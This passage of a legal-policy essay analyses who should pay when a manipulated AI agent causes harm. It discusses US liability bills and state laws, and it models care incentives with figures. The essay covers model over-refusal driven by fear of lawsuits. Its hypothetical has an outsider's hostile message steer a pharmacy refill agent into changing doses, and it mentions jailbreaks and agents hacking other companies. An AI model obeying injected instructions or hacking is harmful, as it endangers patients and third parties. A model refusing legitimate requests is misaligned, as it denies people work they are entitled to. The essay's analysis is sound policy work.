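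Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to fill this gap with the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would set different standards for operators and developers, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). An operator, which runs the agent, would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put in place reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims, and the bill would let federal and state attorneys general bring cases.

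"Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is a low bar for a crime. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley has described the bill more narrowly, as covering reckless design and deployment. Recklessness usually requires a person to disregard a serious risk they know about, so a supplier that carelessly overlooked a weakness might be liable under a negligence standard but not under a recklessness standard. The difference may shrink in practice. One lawyer told Johnson that after several such incidents, a company can hardly say it didn't know what its agents could do.

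Bad publicity about hacking won't help the patients much here. The outsider manipulated the chain's own agent, which then changed records it had permission to change. The bill better fits the stranger variant, in which a user jailbreaks an assistant to break into somebody's computer. In that case the attacker already has the necessary criminal intent, and the bill would give prosecutors a way to pursue the supplier, which usually lacks that intent.

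On October 1, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) described the bill as already introduced, while Roll Call that morning still called it upcoming.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on October 7. According to Stanciuc, the bill would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

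Even under strict liability, the supplier could still blame the outsider for the injuries. How much the CLAIM Act would help victims of an attack therefore depends on how its final text treats intervening crimes.

### A model bill for the states

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* for state legislatures to adopt. Under the bill, a frontier model would count as a product even if the supplier only hosts it. Its definition of a frontier model covers general models that could kill or seriously injure people if they ran without meaningful human control, which probably includes any model able to run the refill agent.

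The supplier counts as the manufacturer unless it proves that somebody else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Prompts, database connections and routine fine-tuning don't count as substantial alteration, and neither does any change that the supplier should have known the release would make possible. That last exclusion matters most for downloadable weights, because their supplier could rarely use the exception when users train the safeguards out of the model.

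The bill keeps the ordinary tests for a defect but adds factors that a court must consider, including whether the safeguards were reasonably robust against jailbreaking, prompt injection and removal by fine-tuning, and whether independent testers had attacked the model before release. A supplier that matched the state of the art could still lose if its practices fell short of those in the bill. Suppliers would have to keep records of their tests and incidents for at least six years. If a supplier failed to produce them, the court could assume that they would have hurt its case.

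Once a court finds the model defective, every developer, distributor and deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause is jointly and severally liable. The attacker is none of these, so the patients could collect the full $10 million from either company, even in a state that now uses several liability. The court would divide the loss between the companies according to each company's causal contribution, role in the defect, access to information about the model's risks and closeness to the harm. The chain was closer to the harm but the supplier knew more about the model, so the earlier ratio of 25 to 15 might change.

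Any promise to indemnify a frontier developer would be void, but the developer could still promise to reimburse its customers.

This joint liability depends on a defect in the model. If the model was sound and the chain's permissions were the only problem, the state's existing law would govern the patients' claims. The Future of Life Institute's companion proposal, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, but ten million dollars in harm from wrong doses would be far too small to qualify.

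### Bills that would limit liability

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, took the opposite approach in the RISE Act of June 2025. It would protect an AI developer from civil liability for errors when a learned professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes how it trained and tested the model, and a specification of how the model should behave. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures and keep these documents up to date. The protection wouldn't cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and the professional would remain liable for malpractice.

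The bill assumes that a professional reviews the model's output before it can injure anyone. That is reasonable for a doctor who checks a suggested diagnosis, but a professional who reads only the output may be unable to tell that a hostile message produced it.

A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected suppliers in much larger disasters. It covered "critical harms," such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or property damage of at least $1 billion. A frontier developer would not have been liable for such harm if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. If a terrorist jailbroke a model to build a weapon and caused harm on that scale, the victims could not have recovered damages from a developer that had published its reports and had only been careless. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed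 it.

Strangely, the threshold would let a person sue a careless supplier that contributed to her injury if she was one of ten victims, but not if she was one of a thousand. The shield does not appear to have become law.

### Enacted state laws

California's AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Humanoid Liability, a legal information website. It doesn't create strict liability, and defendants can still raise other defenses.

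In the pharmacy case, the chain could not avoid liability by saying the agent had made its own decision. It could still argue that the outsider caused the harm or that the supplier was more at fault. AB 316 therefore helps victims of a malfunction more than victims of an attack. Under a similar rule in Utah, a company accused of violating the state's consumer protection laws can't defend itself by saying generative AI committed the violation.

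Texas has gone further toward protecting companies from liability for other people's misuse, but only under one statute. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage violence, self-harm or crime. A company is not liable under the Act merely because someone else used its system in a forbidden way. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, but injured patients could still sue under Texas tort law.

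California and New York have also passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Each state can seek fines from a developer that breaks its rules, but neither law gives an injured person a claim for damages. A patient might still use a developer's plan as evidence of what the developer knew and had promised to do.

### Federal override of state law

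Most of the rules that decide the pharmacy case are state tort law, so a federal statute that overrides state law could change the result even if it doesn't mention damages. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress can pass a statute that overrides a state's tort law.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that might change developers' liability. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design those models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override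 state AI laws. The senators had not published the text by mid-September.

The effect of the override depends on its exact wording. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted a statute that bars states from imposing requirements on medical devices beyond the federal ones. It held that "requirements" included the duties behind ordinary tort claims, so a patient injured by a federally approved catheter lost his case. If the AI bill used similar language, a supplier whose model had passed federal review could make the same argument. If the argument succeeded, the patients would lose their state claims against the supplier, and the duty of care they received under the bill would concern catastrophes.

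The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is narrower. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment. General negligence law should survive because it doesn't specifically regulate AI. The draft would be more likely to override a state law based on the Future of Life Institute's bill, which applies only to frontier models and concerns how companies train and test them. The draft also sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety rules, but these wouldn't compensate a patient.

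Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft of the Trump America AI Act would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the draft would override some state AI rules while allowing states to provide greater protection. A general savings clause may also preserve much of state consumer law.

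### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who is liable | Standard | Deliberate misuse | Who bears the attacker's share | Can contracts shift the loss? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and some deployers | Negligence and strict product liability | Developer may be liable if the misuse was foreseeable | Unclear | Not by waiving rights or unreasonably limiting liability | Not enacted |
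| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents that hack | Developers: reasonable safeguards; operators: knowledge | Covered if it leads to hacking | Unclear | Unclear | Not enacted |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Strict liability | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Draft |
| Future of Life Institute's state bill | Developers, distributors and deployers | Defect in the model | Weak safeguards count toward a defect | The companies | Not by indemnifying the frontier developer | Model text |
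| Senate duty-of-care draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Duty to design against catastrophic risks | Unclear | Depends on which state laws survive | Unclear | Not enacted |
| RISE Act | Professionals; developers only if they lose the shield | Existing law, with a conditional shield | Shield may apply if the developer was not reckless | Existing state law | Existing law | Not enacted |
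| Illinois SB 3444 | Frontier developers that lose the shield | Intent or recklessness, if the developer published its reports | Shield applies to critical harms | Victims, if the supplier is the only solvent defendant | Existing law | Apparently not enacted |
| California AB 316 | No new liability | Existing law, without the autonomy defense | Company may still blame the attacker | Existing California law | Existing law | In force |

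The November election has a limited immediate effect because the old Congress sits until January 3, 2027. Any federal bill it hasn't passed by then dies, and a member of the new Congress must reintroduce it. Durbin and Lummis did not seek reelection, so the AI LEAD and RISE Acts will need new lead sponsors in the Senate. Hawley and Murphy were not up for election and can reintroduce their own bill. Trump remains president and can veto whatever the new Congress passes.

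### The pharmacy case under the AI LEAD and RISE Acts

Suppose the AI LEAD Act is law when the outsider attacks. The patients sue the supplier as the developer of the model and the chain as the developer of the agent. Their claim against the supplier relies on the safeguard that its competitors used, and their claim against the chain relies on the missing dose limit. They don't have to argue about whether a hosted model is a product, and neither company can defeat the claim merely by showing that somebody misused its system.

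If the court accepts that each company caused the whole harm, the patients can collect the full $10 million from either. The companies might then split it in the earlier ratio, with the chain paying $6.25 million and the supplier $3.75 million. If the court reads "portion" as a percentage and assigns 60% to the attacker, the chain owes $2.5 million, the supplier owes $1.5 million, and the patients cannot recover the other $6 million under the federal claim. They could ask the court to apply a more generous state rule instead. The ambiguous phrase therefore matters more to the patients than most of the bill's rules on proving a defect.

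The chain might persuade the judge that it is only a deployer and neither modified nor misused the model. If the supplier could pay, the judge would then have to dismiss the chain from the federal claim. That would be a poor result, because the chain would be dismissed first even though it omitted the cheapest precaution. The patients would need a negligence claim under state law to keep it in court.

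The RISE Act would probably not protect the supplier on the original facts. No pharmacist used the agent to make a professional judgment, because the chain had let it change doses by itself. State law would decide the case, as it does now.

Now suppose a pharmacist did approve each dose but missed the changes the outsider had caused. If the supplier had published the required documents and was not reckless, it could claim the shield. The patients would reply that the bill was not meant to cover a successful attack as an "error". If the supplier won that argument, it would pay nothing. If the jury also kept the same percentages, the patients would collect only the chain's $2.5 million in a state with several liability. In a state that reallocated the shares of both the attacker and the protected supplier, the chain would owe the whole $10 million.

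## Which division of liability gives the right incentives

The rules and bills differ in how much the patients collect and who pays them, and they also affect what the companies do before an attack. A pharmacy chain that expects to pay $6.25 million after an attack has more reason to buy a dose limit than one that expects to pay $2.5 million. Some divisions of the loss give one company no financial reason to take care.

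### The cheapest cost avoider

The law professor Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. Calabresi and Hirschoff built a test for strict liability on this idea of the "cheapest cost avoider". Under Learned Hand's formula, a court decides whether a precaution was worth its cost. Under their test, the court asks only which party was better placed to make that comparison and act on it. That party pays for the accident and can then decide whether the precaution is worth buying.

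This approach is attractive for AI because judges would not have to decide how good a filter should be. It works best when one party's care makes the other's unnecessary, as when two cars are about to collide and it's enough for one driver to brake.

The chain looks like the cheapest avoider in the pharmacy case, because it could have added a dose limit at little cost. But if the chain always paid for all the harm, the supplier would have little reason to improve a model that many other companies also use.

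The attacker could have avoided the harm more easily than either company, by not sending the message. He is already liable for all of it, but that does little to deter someone who doesn't expect to pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish defendants who never come to court from those who come but can't pay. Higher damages can in principle make up for a low chance of catching a wrongdoer, but only if he can pay them. An untraceable attacker may well be unable to pay too, so any extra care has to come from the companies.

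### Two precautions against the same attack

Suppose a successful attack on a pharmacy chain causes $10 million in harm, and its probability each year depends on whether the integrator and the supplier take precautions. Each integrator's precaution costs $100,000 a year. The supplier's precaution costs $400,000 a year, however many customers it has. The last two columns show the expected harm plus the cost of the precautions.

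| Who takes precautions | Chance of a successful attack | Total yearly cost, one customer | Total yearly cost, 100 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | $1 million | $100 million |
| Supplier only | 4% | $800,000 | $40.4 million |
| Integrators only | 3% | $400,000 | $40 million |
| Both | 1% | $600,000 | $20.4 million |

If the supplier has only one customer, only the integrator should take precautions. Once the integrator has taken them, the supplier's precaution would lower the chance of an attack from 3% to 1%, which prevents $200,000 of expected harm at a cost of $400,000. With 100 such customers, the same precaution prevents $20 million of expected harm, so both the supplier and the integrators should take precautions. The supplier's precaution is worth its cost if the supplier has more than two such customers.

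With 100 pharmacy chains, a court that looked for a single cheapest avoider would therefore be wrong whether it picked the integrators or the supplier. If only one side took care, the total cost would be about twice the minimum.

### What a fixed share of the loss achieves

Now suppose that each company pays a fixed share of the damages after every attack, however careful it was, and that the supplier has taken its precaution. The integrator's own precaution costs $100,000 and lowers the chance of an attack from 4% to 1%. That prevents $300,000 of expected harm, so the integrator should take the precaution.

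Under several liability, with the jury's earlier shares, the integrator bears $2.5 million. Taking the precaution would save it 3% of that, or $75,000, which is less than the precaution costs, so it does nothing. If the court reallocates the attacker's share, the integrator bears $6.25 million and takes the precaution, because doing so saves it $187,500. The precaution is worth its cost to the integrator only if it bears more than a third of the harm, about $3.3 million.

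Besides leaving patients without compensation, the attacker's unpaid $6 million can therefore raise the total yearly cost. If all 100 integrators skip their precaution, that cost rises from $20.4 million to $40.4 million.

The supplier needs a much smaller share, because it pays for its precaution once and benefits from it at every customer. Even when all the integrators are careful, the supplier would take the precaution if it bore just over $200,000 per attack. The integrators could therefore bear most of the loss without making the supplier less careful. But if they had to reimburse the supplier for everything, it would save nothing by taking the precaution.

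The market might correct this if integrators could tell which model was safer. Each would save $200,000 a year if the supplier took its precaution, so 100 of them should be willing to pay a little more for a safer model. But they can learn little from published jailbreak tests about attacks on refill agents.

Reallocating liability doesn't always get both companies to take care either. If the integrator's precaution cost $200,000, it would still be worth taking to prevent $300,000 of harm, but an integrator that saved only $187,500 by taking it wouldn't do so. Fixed shares can't add up to more than the whole loss, so they can't give both companies the full benefit of their own care.

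### How negligence changes the calculation

A company that takes reasonable care pays nothing under a negligence rule, even if an attack succeeds. Suppose the court regards both precautions as reasonable care and the supplier has taken its own. An integrator that skips its precaution would owe $2.5 million after a successful attack, so its expected payment is 4% of that, or $100,000. If it takes the precaution, its expected payment drops to zero. The saving rises from $75,000 to $100,000, which is exactly what the precaution costs.

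In practice the chain would save more, because a careful supplier would be assigned no share of the liability. If the jury kept the 60-to-25 ratio between the attacker and the chain, a careless chain would owe about $2.9 million, so acting would save it about $118,000. In a state that reallocates the attacker's share, a careless chain would owe the full $10 million, so acting would save it $400,000. Negligence liability can therefore give each company a strong reason to act, even though together they never owe more than $10 million for a single attack.

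The disadvantage is that when both companies are careful, attacks still succeed at about one chain in 100 each year, and the injured patients recover nothing from either company.

The rule also depends on the court knowing which precautions were worth taking. A jury can easily see that no pharmacist approved a dose, but judging whether a supplier trained its model well is much harder. The supplier may therefore spend too much on safeguards that look good in court and too little on ones that are hard to explain.

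### Integrators that cannot pay

The calculation so far depends on every company being able to pay its share. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines what happens when that isn't true. A person with $30,000 who might owe $100,000 acts as though the possible liability were only $30,000. Under strict liability, people with few enough assets take no care, and care rises with wealth. Under negligence, people start to take proper care at a lower level of wealth, because proper care frees them from liability instead of just making it less likely.

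The pharmacy figures give the same pattern. Suppose the integrator owes the full $10 million but can pay only what it has. Under strict liability, it takes the precaution only if it has more than about $3.3 million, while under negligence $2.5 million is enough. A startup with $3 million would therefore take the precaution only under negligence, and one with $1 million wouldn't take it under either rule.

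Joint liability can help with the poorer startup, because a supplier that must pay the other $9 million has a reason to watch its customers. Getting the startup to take the precaution saves the supplier an expected $270,000 a year, so the supplier could pay the $100,000 itself and still save money. It could also require a dose limit as a condition of access. This works if the supplier is strictly liable. Under negligence, a careful supplier owes nothing, so it has no such reason to check its customers unless courts treat checking as part of reasonable care.

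Compulsory insurance is another answer. Companies with few assets tend to buy too little insurance, since part of the premium covers losses they would never have paid. In Shavell's example, a company with $30,000 in assets that buys a $100,000 policy would spend seven-tenths of the premium on liability it could never have paid. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance can improve decisions about risk but may shut out some companies with little money. It tends to make companies more careful when insurers can observe how much care they take, and less careful when insurers can't. For example, an insurer can easily confirm that software enforces a dose limit, but will have more trouble finding out whether a pharmacist reads each request before approving it.

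### The case for strict liability

*Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. People who do either are liable for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Under the Third Restatement, this rule covers an activity that is not in common usage and leaves a highly significant risk despite reasonable care. Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models is uncommon because it takes so much computing, so whether the rule applies depends on how much risk remains.

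His best economic argument is that negligence lets companies undertake too much of a risky activity. Suppose a chain's refill agent is worth $150,000 a year to it. Even with both precautions, the agent causes $100,000 in expected harm, and the chain's own precaution costs another $100,000. The total exceeds the agent's value, so the chain shouldn't run it. Under negligence, a careful chain owes no damages, so it pays only for its precaution and runs the agent anyway. Under strict liability with a $6.25 million share, it also expects to pay $62,500 in damages, so running the agent is unprofitable.

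Ramakrishnan replies that negligence can cover this problem too, because releasing a product at all may be careless if the remaining risk is too great. Pennsylvania's highest court likewise held in 2014 that a company breaches its duty by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone. That answer is convincing for a plainly dangerous model, but less so for a marginally unprofitable refill agent, because few juries would call running one careless.

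They also disagree about proof of causation. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that a victim who shows that a developer skipped a safety test must still show that the test would have prevented her injury, which is hard because these systems are so opaque. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement when the evidence of negligence is strong. One of his examples is a 1998 opinion by Judge Calabresi. Under that opinion, if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it.

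After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July, Porcaro (2026) suggested in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that a model's host and its user should be jointly and severally liable without proof of fault. Juries would then not have to decipher cutting-edge research. In the pharmacy case, both the supplier and the chain would presumably be liable. Porcaro admits that the doctrine of ultrahazardous activities has traditionally concerned physical harm, so applying it to the theft variant would be a stretch.

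### Harm larger than the company

Strict liability works badly when the harm could be many times what the company owns. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets can choose between three safety programs for a model that might cause $200 billion in harm. The last column shows each program's cost plus the developer's own expected loss under strict liability, which can't exceed its assets.

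| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Total expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive program would be best for society, but a developer that considered only money would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the better programs, because a jury might then find that it was careful, but his figures support this only for the advanced program. If courts required the advanced program, the developer would buy it for $50 million and escape liability. If they required the comprehensive program, the developer would do better to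 stay with the basic one, risk bankruptcy and save $140 million.

No rule that makes the developer pay only after a catastrophe could give it a reason to spend more than $100 million on safety, because that is all it expects to lose without a safety program. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes Weil's proposal to address this problem by letting people sue AI companies over "nearly catastrophic" disasters. Companies would pay punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been far worse, while they still had the money. This works only if such accidents happen before a catastrophe and courts can estimate how much worse they might have been.

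Insolvency is a good reason to doubt strict liability for catastrophes, but a weak one for wrong doses in the pharmacy case, since a large supplier can pay $10 million. It matters more if the defendant is a small integrator, which may not be able to pay that much.

### Benefits that the supplier doesn't capture

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a supplier would pay for all the harm its model causes but earn only part of the benefit. Suppose the supplier's precaution in the pharmacy example also blocked legitimate uses worth $25 million a year, of which the supplier would have earned $5 million. The precaution prevents $20 million of harm among 100 careful chains, so society is better off without it. But if the supplier pays $3.75 million after every attack, installing the precaution saves it $7.5 million and loses it only $5.4 million. The supplier will therefore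 install the precaution, even though users lose more than patients gain.

A court that applied negligence correctly would count the full $25 million and not hold the supplier liable for omitting the precaution. Jurors may find this hard, because they see the injured patients but not the thousands of people who got a useful answer. Ramakrishnan acknowledges this and suggests that judges dismiss more of the weaker claims early.

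Over-refusal could be especially common in medicine. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common drug. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer to hurt themselves, it might make the model refuse far too often. Williams and colleagues see a similar danger in regulation, since suppliers required to prevent risky changes by customers could restrict what customers may change too tightly.

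Weil would subsidize beneficial AI and keep strict liability for harm. This solves the problem in theory, but Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy wouldn't change the supplier's decision about a particular answer. A grant for medical AI is worth the same whether or not the model answers a question about doses. Only a payment tied to each useful capability would work, and it is hard to imagine a government administering one.

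Ramakrishnan's related objection, that foundation models have too many uses for suppliers to insure against them all, is also stronger for some losses than for others. Insurers can price the risk of a pharmacy agent with a known list of drugs, but the possible losses from an assistant that anyone can use for anything are much harder to estimate.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States handles liability for nuclear power. A 1957 law caps liability for an accident at the most insurance the industry can get, so victims can expect fast payment up to the cap. Operators also remain liable for harm that outsiders cause if security was inadequate. A similar cap for AI would make the risk insurable, but the public would bear any losses above the cap, and the supplier would have less reason to prevent the largest ones.

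### Different rules for different uses

Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that courts and legislatures should choose among negligence, product liability, strict liability and specially designed rules according to how the AI is used and the type of harm. Tort law has moved toward more uniform standards of care for centuries, but they think AI calls for less uniform ones.

This fits the worked examples fairly well. The arguments about lost benefits are strong for an assistant that teaches programming and weak for an agent that lets outsiders change doses. A legislature might therefore keep negligence for the assistant and impose strict liability on the company that runs the agent.

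However, the same model may run both, so the supplier would face different rules depending on what its customers built. Courts would also have to decide where each rule begins. Ramakrishnan raises this problem for strict liability limited to abnormally dangerous capabilities. A model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself might qualify, but it is unclear whether one that only finds weaknesses in sophisticated code would. He thinks any sensible line would depend on how risky each capability is and how good the reasons are for releasing it, which courts would already consider under negligence.

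### Joint liability that contracts cannot shift

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) divides liability by how a company deploys AI and where the problem comes from. Its example of a one-time deployment is a parking garage that reads license plates. The developer should be liable if the system fails because the country changes its plates, while the garage should be liable if somebody gets in with a fake plate. For systems that companies keep updating, such as a chatbot built on a large language model, the paper would make the developer and the deployer jointly liable for adversarial attacks.

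Under this approach, the chain and the supplier of a regularly updated hosted model would share liability in the pharmacy case. The chain would probably bear it alone if it had built the agent on a fixed copy of a model.

Kretschmer and colleagues also want the developer to have a duty to correct unlawful results quickly, which it could not pass to its customers by contract. The company that deals with the user may lack the knowledge or technical ability to fix the model. This proposal is sensible, and the two-precaution example supports it, since a supplier that can shift the whole cost to its customers has no direct reason to act.

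This doesn't mean the law should void every indemnity. If a contract made the chain pay most of the damages, the supplier would still have enough reason to take its precaution as long as it kept a small share. A rule that let companies divide the loss but stopped either from shifting all of it would interfere less with useful bargains than a ban on indemnities. The right minimum share would depend on the number of customers and the cost of the precautions, which a legislature could only guess.

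### Open weights

For open-source AI, Kretschmer and colleagues would place liability first on the deployer that adapts the model. A pharmacy chain that downloads and runs a model would then have a reason to add its own filters. This rule does nothing in the stranger variant, where the attacker downloads the model and so is its deployer, and his victim would still have nobody to collect damages from.

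Making the supplier strictly liable for every download would discourage releases that have benefits. Ramakrishnan says these benefits include independent safety research and less market power for a few large companies. He adds that once many models can find software weaknesses, one more open model may help defenders more than attackers. A negligence rule could take this into account, so a release that was careless one year might be reasonable the next.

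Liability can also encourage developers to publish a model's weights, which is riskier than hosting the model. Victims can use a hosted model's logs to prove that the attacker used it, but an attacker who runs a downloaded copy may leave no such record. Ramakrishnan notes that this gives a developer a selfish reason to publish the weights under both negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, the developer must weigh this benefit against the risk that a jury will be more likely to find the release itself careless. Under strict liability, the developer doesn't face that added risk, though it would still give up the revenue from hosting the model.

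### The incentive not to look for risks

A supplier that tests its model for weaknesses may create the best evidence against itself. If the tests show that hostile messages can change doses and the supplier does nothing, the patients can use the results to prove negligence and perhaps win punitive damages. A supplier that never ran the tests can more easily claim that it didn't know. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the most serious drawbacks of tort law for AI, because the public depends on developers to discover the risks.

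Strict liability would only partly remove a supplier's incentive to avoid testing its model. The supplier would gain less by claiming ignorance, since it would be liable whether or not it knew of the risk, but test results could still help victims prove that the model caused the harm.

Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic, citing research on nuclear security in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that thorough documentation can significantly reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. This probably holds for a company that fixes the weaknesses it finds, but it is less reassuring for one that finds a weakness nobody knows how to fix.

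Legislators could give developers a stronger financial reason to find out about harm. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, or that don't employ independent investigators. He would also consider penalties for a developer that causes a catastrophe after leaving out a precaution that a comparable company used. He doubts that these changes would be enough, and wants the law to require testing and outside checks before anyone is hurt.

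### Evidence that liability changes companies' conduct

Most of the evidence comes from other industries. Ramakrishnan cites a study which found that private lawyers' investigations directly helped start car recalls. He also cites research suggesting that lawsuits deter companies more by damaging their reputations than by making them pay. If that is true of AI companies, a supplier with a 15% share of the liability might fear the publication of its internal messages more than the damages, and the exact percentages would matter less than the calculations above imply.

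There is also evidence that liability has harmful effects. Ramakrishnan thinks it has probably driven some useful vaccines from the market, and cites a scholar who found that research and production recovered after Congress shielded the makers. On AI, he cites Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, which warns against "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". At least one developer evidently thinks the danger is real, but this doesn't show that lawsuits have made any model refuse more often.

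Some AI companies have changed their products after being sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents filed their suit. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats that November, while several families were suing it. But the Federal Trade Commission had also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and both companies were getting bad publicity, so it is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed. The changes also addressed harm to vulnerable users rather than misuse by attackers.

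Microsoft's copyright terms, which require customers to use a jailbreak filter, are closer to the pharmacy case, because the prospect of paying for lawsuits has at least affected the precautions the company demands. The terms don't show how many customers turned the filter on because of them.

The new European directive could provide better evidence, because it increases liability for products launched after a known date. Researchers could check whether safeguards improve faster after that date. But they would struggle to find a comparison group, because suppliers often offer the same hosted model in Europe and America, and the models change every few months.
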